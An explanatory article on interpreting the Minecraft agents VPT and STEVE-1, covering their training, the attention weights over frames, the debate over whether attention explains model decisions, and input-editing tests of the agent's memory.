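# Reading Memory and Goals in Pretrained Game-Playing Agents Through Attention and Input Edits

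## The agent under study: Minecraft, VPT and attention over frames

Some game-playing agents are large neural networks that receive only the screen image as input and act through a keyboard and mouse, often for many minutes at a stretch. Their behaviour comes from training, so researchers cannot consult a hand-written program to learn how far back an agent's memory reaches, which parts of the picture its actions depend on, or what outcome it pursues. These questions belong to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. Researchers plot which earlier frames the network draws on, change the scene or the frames to see whether the actions change, and disable parts of the network to see what depends on them.

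A policy is the function that turns what the agent has seen into probabilities over its next actions. Here, it is a neural network. A rollout is one run of the agent in the game from a given start.

A central case is VPT, an agent that plays the building and survival game Minecraft. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) developed it at OpenAI and presented it in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*. *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) later examined its network and found, among other things, that VPT attacks a villager standing under leaves as if the villager were a tree trunk.

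### Minecraft as VPT meets it

The Minecraft world is made of blocks of materials such as dirt, wood, stone and ore. In survival mode, a player starts with empty hands in a newly generated landscape, collects blocks by hitting them, and combines them into tools through on-screen menus. Monsters come out at night. A player who dies drops everything and reappears near the starting point.

VPT receives a first-person view of the game 20 times a second. The game draws each frame at 640 by 360 pixels, and the software shrinks it to 128 by 128, the smallest size at which Baker and colleagues could make out the menus. The frame contains what a human player would see, including the health and hunger bars, the agent's own hand, and the hotbar, a row of nine slots along the bottom edge for items within reach. VPT gets no coordinates, inventory list or description of its task. It sees the items outside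 the hotbar only when it opens the inventory screen.

VPT controls 20 keys and buttons, each on or off at every frame: movement, jumping, sneaking, sprinting, attacking, using or dropping an item, opening the inventory, and nine keys for the hotbar slots. It can also move the mouse by one of 11 steps horizontally and 11 vertically, with finer steps for small movements. The mouse turns the agent's view, or moves a cursor when a menu is open. VPT crafts as people do, by dragging items into a grid or clicking through a recipe book.

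At this level of control, even simple actions take many frames. Breaking one log from a tree takes about 60 consecutive frames of attacking, or three seconds. A policy that pressed the attack button with probability 1/2 on each frame would succeed about once in $2^{60}$ attempts.

VPT's final training task was to obtain a diamond pickaxe, which requires making a series of other items first. A player turns logs into planks, then planks into sticks and a crafting table, a block that opens a larger crafting menu. The player uses the table to make a wooden pickaxe, which can mine cobblestone. Cobblestone is used to make a stone pickaxe, which can mine iron ore, and a furnace, which smelts the ore into ingots. Only an iron pickaxe can mine diamonds, and the diamond pickaxe takes three diamonds and two sticks. Proficient players hired by the researchers took a median of 50 seconds (970 actions)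 to make a crafting table and 2.3 minutes to make stone tools. Most of them had no diamond pickaxe after 20 minutes (24,000 actions).

### How VPT learned to play

The internet holds an enormous amount of Minecraft video, but the videos do not record which keys the player pressed or how they moved the mouse. Baker and colleagues therefore first trained a separate network, an inverse dynamics model, to infer these actions from the frames. They trained it on 1,962 hours of play recorded by paid contractors. The task is fairly easy because the model is given the frames after an action as well as those before it. If the view swings left between one frame and the next, the mouse moved left, so the model does not have to infer what the player intended. On contractor play held back from training, it predicted 90.6% of keypresses correctly and accounted for 97% of the variance in mouse movement.

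The researchers then collected about 270,000 hours of online video and filtered out other game modes and footage overlaid with logos or webcam pictures. That left about 70,000 hours, and the inverse dynamics model labelled every frame with an action.

Next came behavioural cloning, which is training by imitation. The policy $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights, sees the frames $o_1, \dots, o_t$ up to the present and assigns a probability to every possible action. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

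$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t)$$

where $a_t$ is the action that the inverse dynamics model inferred. A policy that gave the player's action a probability of 0.5 incurs a cost of 0.69 for that frame, and one that gave it 0.99 incurs a cost of 0.01. Unlike the labelling model, the policy cannot see later frames, so it has to pick up regularities in what people tend to do next.

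Imitation alone produced a recognisable but weak player. It chopped trees, hunted animals, fought zombies at night and took items from village chests. It made 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. Further cloning on about 3,000 hours of video from the opening minutes of new worlds multiplied that rate by 2.5 but added no new skills.

The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the agent plays for itself and training makes actions more likely when they lead to more reward than expected. Episodes lasted ten minutes, or 12,000 frames, and there were about 1.4 million of them. The reward was a fixed payment for each item in the chain, up to a quota:

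| Item | Reward per item | Number rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 1/8 | 8 |
| Planks | 1/20 | 20 |
| Stick | 1/16 | 16 |
| Crafting table | 1 | 1 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 1 | 1 |
| Cobblestone | 1/11 | 11 |
| Stone pickaxe | 1 | 1 |
| Furnace | 1 | 1 |
| Coal | 2/5 | 5 |
| Torch | 1/8 | 16 |
| Iron ore | 4/3 | 3 |
| Iron ingot | 4/3 | 3 |
| Iron pickaxe | 4 | 1 |
| Diamond | 8/3 | no limit |
| Diamond pickaxe | 8 | no limit |

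Each frame of delay multiplied a reward's value by 0.999, so an item collected 1,000 frames (50 seconds) later was worth about 37% as much as one collected immediately.

Reinforcement learning can destroy skills before they have a chance to pay off. The imitation stage had included videos of people smelting iron, for example, but smelting earns nothing until the agent has a furnace and some ore, and by then training may have overwritten whatever the network had picked up. Baker and colleagues therefore added a penalty for drifting away from the pretrained policy:

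$$L = \rho \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{pt}}, \pi_\theta)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{pt}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two policies give every action the same probability and grows as those probabilities differ more. The coefficient $\rho$ started at 0.2 and was multiplied by 0.9995 after each of roughly 4,000 rounds of updates, ending near 0.03. Reward therefore counted for more as training went on, but the finished agent still reflects both reward and habits learned from human play, and a given quirk of its behaviour could come from either.

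Each stage mattered. An agent trained with reinforcement learning from a randomly initialised network never learned to collect logs reliably. An agent that started from the broad imitation policy got as far as iron ore and furnaces but failed to smelt an ingot. An agent that started from the early-game policy but trained without the penalty stalled at logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables.

With all stages and the penalty, VPT made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, collected diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in about 2.5%. Human players with the same objective managed 57%, 15% and 12%. VPT's play is also regular, which makes it easier to study. Jucys and colleagues report that it starts an episode by going to the nearest tree and chopping four logs, then works through the chain, and that it takes three to ten minutes to get a diamond pickaxe when it succeeds.

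### From a frame to an action

VPT exists in several sizes. Jucys and colleagues analyzed the network of about 248 million parameters that Baker and colleagues used for reinforcement learning. It has the same design as the Baker team's 500-million-parameter model, but every layer is half as wide.

A frame enters the network as 128 × 128 pixels with three colour values each, or 49,152 numbers. A stack of convolutional layers first slides small learned filters across the image, which respond to local patterns such as edges and textures. At three points in this stack, the network halves the height and width of the result. Two more layers then condense the result into a vector of 2,048 numbers. The network processes each frame separately up to this point, so an earlier frame can affect the current action only through the layers that follow.

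VPT has four transformer layers, the type used in language models. Each contains 16 attention heads. A head computes a weighted mix of information from several frames and outputs a vector of 128 numbers. Together, the 16 outputs make 2,048 numbers, the same size as the layer's input vector. The layer adds what it derives from them to that input, so the original content is carried along. Two dense layers then process each frame's vector separately before the next transformer layer begins.

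Researchers name heads by layer and position, counting from zero, so head 2.2 is the third head of the third layer. The agent has 64 heads. Each can attend directly to the 128 most recent frames, which gives it a memory window of 6.4 seconds in a task that takes minutes.

The final vector feeds two sets of action probabilities. One covers combinations of buttons. Baker and colleagues cut these down by treating some keys as mutually exclusive, such as forward and back:

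- three pairs of exclusive keys, with one, the other or neither pressed, give 27 possibilities;
- the hotbar gives 10, for nine keys or none;
- four independent buttons give 16;
- the mouse either moves or does not, which gives 2;
- opening the inventory excludes everything else and adds 1.

The total is 27 × 10 × 16 × 2 + 1 = 8,641 (the paper prints 8,461, with two digits swapped). The second set covers the 121 possible mouse movements and is used only if the mouse moves.

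The agent then samples its action from these probabilities. When VPT faces a tree at close range, it may give attacking a probability above 99.99%, so almost every rollout takes the same action at that moment. When two actions are about equally likely, the agent can respond differently to identical frames, and two rollouts from the same start soon diverge.

### The attention formula

Each head contains three learned transformations. The first turns the current frame's vector into a query, $q$. The other two turn the vector of every frame $i$ in the memory window, including the current one, into a key, $k_i$, and a value, $v_i$. The query and keys decide how much each frame counts, and the values are what the head passes on. In its standard form the computation is

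$$a_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

The product $q \cdot k_i$ is large when the query and key point in similar directions. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each vector, keeps the scores from growing with $d$. The exponentials make every score positive, and dividing by their sum makes the results add up to 1. Each $a_i$ is an attention weight, the share of attention that the head gives to frame $i$. The vector $o$ is the attention output.

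In a small example, a head has $d = 4$ and attends over three frames, the third being the current one. The query is (1, 1, 1, 1) and the keys are (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0). The values have only two numbers each, to keep the sums short.

| Frame | $q \cdot k_i$ | Divided by $\sqrt{4}$ | Exponential | Weight $a_i$ | Value $v_i$ | $a_i v_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (1, 0) | (0.665, 0) |
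| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (0, 4) | (0, 0.98) |
| 3 (current) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (2, 2) | (0.18, 0.18) |

The exponentials add to 11.11, and dividing each by that sum gives the weights. Adding the last column gives the output, roughly (0.85, 1.16). Frame 1 has by far the largest weight, but frame 2 contributes more to the output because its value vector is four times as long.

VPT differs from this textbook version in one respect: it adds to each score a term that depends on how many frames ago frame $i$ occurred, so a head can favour the previous frame, for example, regardless of what that frame shows. How to interpret a weight also depends on the head's layer. In layer 0, a frame's vector describes only that frame. From layer 1 onwards, it also contains information that heads in earlier layers brought in from other frames, so a large weight on a frame in layer 3 applies to everything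 the network has gathered at that position.

### STEVE-1, the version that follows instructions

VPT's only input is the screen, so users can't give it a goal, and whatever it pursues is fixed in its weights. In *STEVE-1*, Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a pretrained VPT model to accept a goal as well, using about $60 of computing.

The goal is a vector from MineCLIP, an existing model trained on captioned Minecraft videos to give matching texts and clips similar vectors. STEVE-1 applies a learned linear transformation to the goal vector and adds the result to the vector that the convolutional layers produce for each frame. The transformer layers then run as before on the resulting vectors.

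Training this required recordings labelled with goals, which the researchers made from ordinary play. They picked a moment in a recording, computed the MineCLIP vector of the 16 frames leading up to it, and attached that vector to the preceding stretch of play, so that what the player ended up doing was treated as the goal. The data came to 54 million frames, 39 million from OpenAI's contractors and the rest from rollouts of VPT models. A second, much smaller network learned to turn a written instruction into a vector like that of a matching video. Its training started from 2,000 instructions that the researchers had paired with clips by hand.

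The fine-tuned policy still tended to ignore its goal and play as VPT would. Lifshitz and colleagues countered this with a technique from image generation called classifier-free guidance. At each frame the network computes its action scores twice, with the goal and without it, and combines them:

$$\text{score} = (1 + \lambda)\, f_{\text{with goal}} - \lambda\, f_{\text{without goal}}$$

If an action scores 2 with the goal and 1 without it, setting $\lambda = 1$ raises its score to 3. An action that scores the same either way keeps its score. The adjustment therefore exaggerates the goal's effect on the scores.

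STEVE-1 reliably completed 12 of 13 short early-game tasks, such as collecting dirt or chopping wood, but it is much weaker on long tasks like building a house. It is useful for studying what an agent pursues because an experimenter can swap the goal vector without changing the screen, which is impossible with VPT.

### Why researchers study VPT when stronger agents exist

Researchers study VPT largely because they have access to it. They need a network's parameters to plot its attention weights or switch off a head, and OpenAI published VPT's parameters along with the contractor recordings and the Minecraft environment. Few university groups could have trained such an agent, since the reinforcement learning stage alone took six days on 80 GPUs and more than 56,000 CPUs. Jucys and colleagues chose VPT as one of the largest and most capable open agents acting in a 3D world, and noted that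 SIMA, a more advanced agent from Google DeepMind, was not available for study. STEVE-1's weights are also public.

VPT is no longer close to the state of the art. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) describe four general-purpose coding agents that defeated the game's final boss in 27 hours. Those agents wrote programs that read the game's state as text, and the researchers add that playing from pixels with a keyboard and mouse "remains much harder". SIMA 2 does play that way, and the SIMA Team (2025) reports in *SIMA 2* that it comes close to human success rates in the games it trained on, but InfoQ (2025) reported that only a small group of academics and game developers had access. In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) describe an agent trained on video from more than 1,000 games. Its weights are open to anyone, but it plays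 with a gamepad and receives one frame at a time, so it has no memory of earlier frames to examine.

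## Attention: what its weights and outputs show and what they leave out

Attention weights are the easiest evidence to collect from a network like VPT, because the network already computes them at every frame and a researcher only has to record and plot them. It is much harder to tell from the plots why the agent acted as it did.

A recording of a rollout includes both the attention weights (each frame's share of a head's mix) and the attention outputs (the resulting vectors). It does not include a frame's influence on the action, which is how much the agent's action probabilities change when a researcher alters or removes what a head took from that frame. Measuring this influence requires an intervention, in which the researcher runs the network again with only that change.

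These quantities can differ in VPT for at least two reasons. Each layer passes its input forward, so information about the current frame reaches the action even if every head gives that frame a weight of zero. A head's influence also depends on how close the decision is. For example, if removing a head's contribution lowers the score for attacking by 1, the probability of attacking drops to 27% if it was 50%, but only to 99.97% if it was 99.99%.

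### How to read the plots

Jucys and colleagues plotted the weights of head 2.2 over the first 1,000 frames of an episode, from the first tree to the stone pickaxe. Time runs from left to right. Each moment has a column of 128 cells, one for each frame in the memory window, with the current frame at the bottom and older frames higher up. White means a weight of 0 and black means a weight of 1.

A horizontal line means that the head attends at a fixed delay. A line along the bottom row means it attends to the current frame, and a line one row higher means it attends to the previous frame. A diagonal line means that the head keeps attending to one particular frame as that frame ages. For example, if a block breaks at frame 400, that frame starts in the bottom row, is 50 rows up at frame 450, reaches the top row at frame 527 and leaves the window at frame 528.

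A second plot overlays all 64 heads. For each moment and each row, it shows the largest weight that any head gave. A dark cell therefore means that at least one head attended strongly to that frame, but the plot does not show how many did.

Jucys and colleagues also plotted attention outputs. These plots also have 128 rows, but each row is one of the numbers in a head's output vector, not a frame's age. The colours show z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a number lies above or below its average. In the first 200 frames of an episode, the outputs of head 2.2 show a stripe every four frames, in time with the swing of the agent's arm as it hits a tree. The stripes disappear when the agent looks up, still attacking but now holding a freshly chopped log, which covers less of the screen than the arm did. The stripes therefore seem to depend more on the sight of the arm than on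 the act of attacking, although the view also changed when the agent looked up. The researchers noticed some of their patterns in the outputs before finding them in the weights.

### Recent frames and key-frames

The overlay of all heads has a thick dark band along the bottom because, throughout the episode, at least one head attends to each of the last three or four frames, which cover at most a fifth of a second. Diagonals rise from this band where heads keep attending to particular older frames, the key-frames.

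Jucys and colleagues describe three key-frames and guess at the significance of each. The first shows a dirt block the agent has just destroyed, which may mark the start of digging down. The second shows a cobblestone block just destroyed, which may mean the agent has dug further. The third shows the achievement notice for making a stone pickaxe, the tool the agent needs to mine iron. They suggest that recent frames give the agent information about the immediate past, while key-frames help it recognise which part of the task it has reached. They call this interpretation speculative and say it needs more evidence.

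The idea explains how VPT can succeed in runs that last about 28 to 94 times as long as its memory window. Sometimes one frame is enough to tell what comes next. For example, if the hotbar holds a stone pickaxe but no iron one, the agent should look for iron ore. But VPT also copes when its items are in parts of the inventory visible only with the menu open, which suggests that it draws on earlier frames.

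Key-frames could only be part of the answer, because a head loses direct access to a key-frame once that frame leaves the window. The evidence for their role also consists of examples the researchers picked out by eye. A firmer test would list every broken block and every notice in many episodes, then compare how often a diagonal starts at those frames with how often one starts at frames where nothing notable happens. Even a strong match would only show what heads attend to. Experiments that change the input are needed to test whether the agent would act differently without those frames.

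### Five heads

The same patterns recur from one episode to the next, and Jucys and colleagues describe five heads individually.

Head 0.8 attends to the previous frame whenever the inventory menu is open. Comparing successive frames would help the network track a moving cursor, but the plot doesn't show whether the network uses the head for this.

Head 0.9 almost always attends to the previous frame, but it switches to the current frame when the inventory menu opens or closes. When researchers disable the heads in layer 0 one at a time, disabling this one has the largest effect.

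Head 1.2 mostly attends to every fourth frame. The age-dependent term in VPT's attention scores is a more likely source of this pattern than the four-frame swing of the arm, since the pattern persists when the researchers feed the network one unchanging frame. Unlike many game-playing agents, VPT did not receive frames in groups of four during training, so grouping does not explain the pattern either.

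Head 2.2 has two modes. Much of the time, it keeps attending to specific past frames, which produces diagonals in the attention plot. When the agent looks up to chop the logs above it, the head switches to the current frame, and a short horizontal line appears along the bottom of the plot. The head does not switch when the agent looks down soon afterwards. Many other heads similarly alternate between two modes. "Looking up" is only one possible description of the trigger, because at that moment leaves also fill more of the view and the agent has reached a later stage of chopping. Separating these explanations would require scenes in which only one of these factors changes.

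In the plots of outputs, head 3.3 shows a distinct pattern that begins right after the agent finishes a subtask and needs a crafting table for the next one. The pattern lasts until the agent has selected the table in its hotbar, jumped, placed the table underneath itself and opened it. This happens at several points in an episode. Jucys and colleagues describe the pattern as appearing when the agent decides that it needs the crafting menu. The plot shows when the pattern occurs, but not whether it helps cause these actions.

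Another figure shows how the heads differ at a single moment, just after the agent has placed a crafting table. Heads 0.9 and 1.9 put the most weight on the previous frame, and heads 2.13 and 3.13 on the current one, in which the table has appeared. Other heads put more weight on earlier frames where the inventory menu is open, with or without the recipe book.

### Attention to frames and attention to objects

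None of these plots can show what the agent attended to within a frame. The network that Baker and colleagues built condenses each frame into a single vector before attention begins, with no separate entries for the left and right of the picture or for the objects in it, so a head gives the whole frame one weight.

If VPT is facing a villager under leaves, an attention weight of 0.9 on the current frame means the head took most of its mix from that frame. The weight doesn't show whether the villager, the leaves or the grass in the foreground mattered. Other methods can test this, such as changing one object in the scene at a time.

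Other agents do have attention over parts of the image. Stanić, Tang and colleagues built several for Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, in *Learning to Generalize with Object-centric Agents in the Open World Survival Game* (2022). The player sees an area of 7 by 9 squares from above, with an inventory along the bottom of the screen. One of the agents divides the image into patches. A learned vector supplies the query, each patch supplies a key and a value, and the agent chooses its action from the weighted mix of values. Each weight belongs to one patch, so the weights can be drawn as bright spots over the image.

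In the episodes that Stanić and colleagues show, a nearby tree gets high attention until the agent has collected its wood. The attention then moves to the new piece of wood in the inventory. The agent collects a second piece, builds a table, and later crafts a sword and a pickaxe. At night, a distant zombie gets little attention at first and more as it comes closer, until the agent defeats it. A variant that can attend to any set of pixels also picks out zombies, trees, water and the inventory, in smaller, more numerous spots.

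These maps can distinguish a tree from a zombie in the same frame, which VPT's attention weights cannot. They do not establish whether the areas they highlight influence the agent's actions. Convolutional layers process the image before the agent divides it into patches, so the vector for one patch can contain information about its surroundings. The researchers judged the maps against their own sense of how to play, and all the patch-based examples come from one trained agent.

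They also removed the inventory display from a simpler agent without attention, and its score fell from 10.3 to 6.9 on a scale that combines success rates over 22 achievements. This drop shows that the display affects play, while a bright spot on the inventory in an attention map only suggests it.

### When a large weight contributes little

A frame's value vector can be so short that even a very large weight on it has almost no effect. Suppose a head attends to two frames, with value vectors of two numbers each:

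| Frame | Weight | Value vector | Weight × value | Length of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key-frame, 80 frames old | 0.90 | (0.03, 0.04) | (0.027, 0.036) | 0.045 |
| Current frame | 0.10 | (3, 4) | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 |

The output is (0.327, 0.436). On a plot of the weights, the key-frame would be part of a nearly black diagonal, and the current frame would be barely visible. But the key-frame supplies only about 8% of the output, which would be (0.3, 0.4) without its contribution.

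A large contribution to the output may not affect the action either. If later layers computed the score for attacking as four times the first number minus three times the second, both frames would add zero to that score.

In real networks, a token can receive a large attention weight and still contribute little to a head's output. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) studied BERT, a language model whose heads give large weights to punctuation and to the marker that separates two passages. The study applied the head's final linear transformation to each value vector, multiplied the result by the attention weight, and measured the length of the product. The separator's contributions were small, because its transformed value vector tended to be shorter when its weight was larger (rank correlation −0.69). This fits an earlier proposal that a head attends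 to the separator when no other token provides useful information. The head's weights must add up to 1, so it has to put weight on some token even then. Researchers call the tokens that receive this weight attention sinks.

Models that process images also have sinks. *VisiPruner* (2025) reports that certain image patches receive high weights but have much smaller value vectors. In one example, removing these patches shifted 0.051 of their total weight of 0.053 to similar sinks in the text of the model's instructions. *See What You Are Told* (2025) describes a more direct check, in which researchers block attention from the text to the suspected sinks and then measure the model's performance.

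Some of VPT's key-frames could be attention sinks. A frame with a notice across it looks different from its neighbours, and a head might give it high weight for that reason alone when no frame contains relevant information. The attention plot would then show the same diagonal as it would if the frame carried information about the stage of the task. Plotting each weight multiplied by the length of the frame's value vector would help distinguish the two cases.

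### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers working on text had already debated how much attention weights explain. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) objected to the habit of highlighting the words with the largest weights as the reason for a model's answer. They argued that if the weights explain an answer, the weights should agree with other measures of which words matter, and moving them to different words should change the answer.

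They tested this on recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and keep a running summary. A single attention layer then combined the results. The tasks included judging film reviews, answering questions and recognising diagnoses in medical notes. They compared the attention weights with how sensitive the answer was to each word and how much it changed when they deleted that word. On film reviews, the agreement between the weights and the sensitivity measure was about 0.37, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. On telling hockey posts from baseball posts, it was about 0.1.

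Jain and Wallace next changed the weights while leaving the rest of the network alone. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the answer. They also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but kept the answer nearly the same, and they usually found some. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste", while an alternative set emphasised "was" and gave the same answer. They concluded that it would be misleading to present either word as the cause. One exception was medical notes showing that a patient had diabetes, where a few words strongly indicated the diagnosis and moving attention away from them did change the answer.

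In their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that attention weights agree only weakly with other measures, but objected to the experiments with altered weights. They argued that a network learns its attention weights together with everything else, so weights substituted from outside do not belong to any model that training could have produced. They also thought the search was too unconstrained, because it looked for new weights separately for each text, and the words of a 179-word film review can be weighted in a great many ways that give the same yes-or-no answer. Finding an alternative explanation, they added, does not make the original one false.

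They proposed stricter tests, one of which was to train the network with equal weights on every word. On two news datasets, this worked about as well as learned attention, with accuracy scores of 0.960 against 0.964 and 0.934 against 0.942. Such tasks cannot settle the dispute because the networks do not need attention to solve them. But on the diabetes task, equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706.

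For another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete networks to give the same answers as the original while attending to different words. They succeeded, though the weights differed less than those Jain and Wallace had found. They then used each set of weights to guide a simpler network that processed every word in isolation:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
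|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were much more useful than the alternatives on three of the four tasks, so they contained some information about which words matter.

The disagreement is largely about what an explanation has to do. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a faithful one, which describes what produced the answer. Several plausible explanations can coexist. For faithful explanations, they accept Jain and Wallace's worry that if a model can give the same answer with very different weights, the weights alone do not show how it got from the input to the answer.

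Jucys and colleagues' account of key-frames is plausible in this sense, but the plots cannot establish that it is faithful. Neither side of the dispute studied a network with as many heads and attention layers as VPT, but some of the reasoning carries over. Jain and Wallace found much better agreement, about 0.65 on film reviews, when they replaced the recurrent network with one that kept the words separate. They suspected that the recurrent network mixed the words together before attention reached them. VPT's frames stay separate only in layer 0, so the descriptions of heads 0.8 and 0.9 are better supported than those of heads 2.2 and 3.3. The test with equal weights would also be easy to adapt by giving all 128 frames the same weight in one head and checking whether the action probabilities change.

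### Attending to the right place and still getting it wrong

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, have attention that runs over patches of the image, so researchers can check whether it falls on the right spot. In recent work, it often did even when the model's answer was wrong.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, used images in which people had marked the region containing the answer. In the deeper layers of several models, that region received much more attention than the rest of the image, whether or not the model answered correctly. The researchers then used the attention weights to highlight the region in the image and asked the questions again. Accuracy improved across four model families, so the weights had been high on evidence that the models were failing to use. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) describes a similar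 failure with altered pictures, such as animals with three legs. The model attended to the relevant details but still miscounted.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models perceived the evidence. The attention weights alone can't establish this, because a patch can receive a lot of attention after the model has already lost the detail that matters. *InCue* (2026), which tests a method for pulling attention towards the relevant part of an image, found such cases among very small objects. In other cases, expectations learned from text, such as that fire hydrants are red, overrode the visual evidence. Sometimes the method moved the model towards the correct answer but not far enough to change its choice.

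Attention carries some information about success. In *Mind's Eye* (2026), a set of visual puzzles, attention to the correct option had a correlation of 0.34 with answering correctly. But even in the quarter of cases with the most attention to the correct option, the models got 35.7% right, while people score above 80%. When the models were wrong, they had attended about equally to the correct option and the one they chose.

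*RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents, comes closest to VPT's situation. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a vision-language model in four environments, including FrozenLake, in which the agent crosses a grid while avoiding holes. Its success rate there rose from 16% to 78%, and it also got better at answering questions about the images, such as how many holes they contained. To find the source of the improvement, the researchers trained small classifiers to read the number of holes from the model's internal activity. The classifiers' accuracy stayed between 66% and 69% for the part of the model that first processes the image, but rose from 81% to about 92% in a middle layer of the language model.

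Attention to the image also increased slightly, from 0.340 to 0.358 of the average for all inputs. Zhang and colleagues tested whether attention mattered by artificially raising the untrained model's attention to the image. Accuracy at counting holes rose from 28.9% to 33.9%, and the gains in the other environments were between 1 and 3 percentage points. Raising attention to the text lowered hole-counting accuracy to 23.3%. Attention therefore has a modest effect on these answers, but the experiment did not test whether the agent would also complete more tasks.

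Attention can be just as hard to interpret in video models, which also combine information across frames. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (Chereddy, 2026) compared two bowling videos, one ending in a strike and one in a gutter ball. One head's attention followed the ball to the pins in the first video and settled on the gutter and the untouched pins in the second. In the strike video, zeroing the 10% of image patches that contributed most to the answer "bowling" lowered that answer's score only from 17.0 to 16.7, with the runner-up at 9.1. The attention pattern therefore does not show that the model recognises bowling by watching the ball.

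## Memory: whether the past changes what the agent does next

VPT takes three to ten minutes to make a diamond pickaxe, but none of its attention heads can attend to a frame more than 6.4 seconds old. Jucys and colleagues compare the agent to Clive Wearing, a musician whose amnesia left him with about seven seconds of memory but who could still play long piano pieces. Key-frames may help VPT keep its place in the task. To test this, researchers have to change the past, or the record of it, and see whether the agent's next action changes.

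An earlier event can affect VPT's next action by three routes:

- A head can attend directly to a frame that shows the event, as long as that frame is still in the memory window.
- The network can carry a trace of the event forward. When a head attends to a frame, information from it enters the current frame's vector, and later frames can attend to that vector after the original frame has left the window.
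- The event can leave something in the game world, such as a log in the inventory, a crafting table on the ground or a shaft in the rock, which the agent sees later.

Baker and colleagues chose not to clear the network's memory when VPT dies in the game, so that the agent could take its death into account. For the next 6.4 seconds, attention heads can attend to the frames that show the death. For some time after that, only traces carried forward inside the network remain. Once these are gone too, the only evidence left is in the game world, where an empty inventory after a death looks much like one at the start of an episode.

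### How far a trace can travel

Each transformer layer in VPT computes a key and a value for the new frame and caches them with those of earlier frames, so VPT does not process old frames again at every step. CraftJarvis' *Built-in Models*, the documentation of a Minecraft toolkit that reuses most of OpenAI's code, shows that each call to the policy during play takes the current frame and a memory state, and returns an action and an updated memory state for the next call.

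Since the keys and values cached from layer 1 onwards include information from other frames, a trace can move forward in hops, one per layer. The longest possible route to an action at frame 1,000 looks like this:

| Layer | Frame being processed | Oldest frame the layer can attend to |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 873 |
| 2 | 873 | 746 |
| 1 | 746 | 619 |
| 0 | 619 | 492 |

Each hop covers at most 127 frames, because the window of 128 includes the current frame. Four hops, one per layer, cover up to 508 frames, or 25.4 seconds. The chain stops there because layer 3 never feeds back into layer 0. A recurrent network, by contrast, feeds its summary of the past back into itself at every step, so it can in principle hold information indefinitely.

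This is an upper bound inferred from the architecture. To reach it, every layer would have to pick up the information at the edge of its window and pass it on intact, and nothing suggests that VPT learned to do so.

The calculation also depends on the window length. The settings released with the model list an attention memory of 256 frames and a chunk length of 128. These figures are consistent with a 128-frame window if the 256 frames include the chunk being processed and the 128 cached frames before it. Park, Cho and Ahn (2025), in *MrSteve*, also report that STEVE-1 keeps only its last 128 hidden states. If each layer could instead reach back 256 frames, the bound would rise to about 51 seconds.

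A successful run is 7 to 24 times as long as VPT's 25.4-second memory span. So if an action in the fifth minute depends on an event in the first, the information must have reached VPT through the game. For example, the agent might see a tool in its hotbar or find itself at the bottom of a shaft it dug earlier.

The pickaxe task suits such an agent because the inventory records most of its progress. Park and colleagues describe a task where it does not. An agent looking for a tree walks past a cow, collects a log, fetches a bucket of water and is then told to get meat. By then the cow is out of sight, and the inventory doesn't record where it was. STEVE-1 has to explore at random until it finds another.

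Park and colleagues built an agent, MrSteve, that keeps a separate memory of what it saw, where and when. It did much better than earlier agents on sequences of tasks. They also gave it a new exploration strategy and a new navigation policy, so we can't tell from the comparison with STEVE-1 how much the memory contributed.

### Removing and replacing what VPT has seen

Jucys and colleagues tested how VPT plays without memory by resetting the transformer's hidden state to its initial value at every step, so the agent had only the current frame. It barely managed to run to a tree, chopped one log with difficulty and failed to craft anything. VPT therefore needs earlier frames, even when a person could tell from one frame what to do next.

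The test is less informative about what VPT needs its memory for. Chopping takes uninterrupted attacking, and crafting takes a series of small mouse movements. An agent that cannot tell whether it is halfway through a movement would probably fail at both, whether or not it normally keeps track of its stage in the task. The test conditions are also very different from training, where the memory was empty only at the start of a recording or episode. Some of the failure may come from combinations that never occurred in training, such as an open crafting menu with an empty memory.

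The other three tests used recorded play. VPT gives the same action probabilities whenever it processes the same sequence of frames, so the researchers could alter some frames, run the network again and attribute any difference to the alteration. The recording also doesn't respond to the agent's choices, so a changed action can't affect what the agent sees later, and any lasting effect of the alteration has to come from inside the network.

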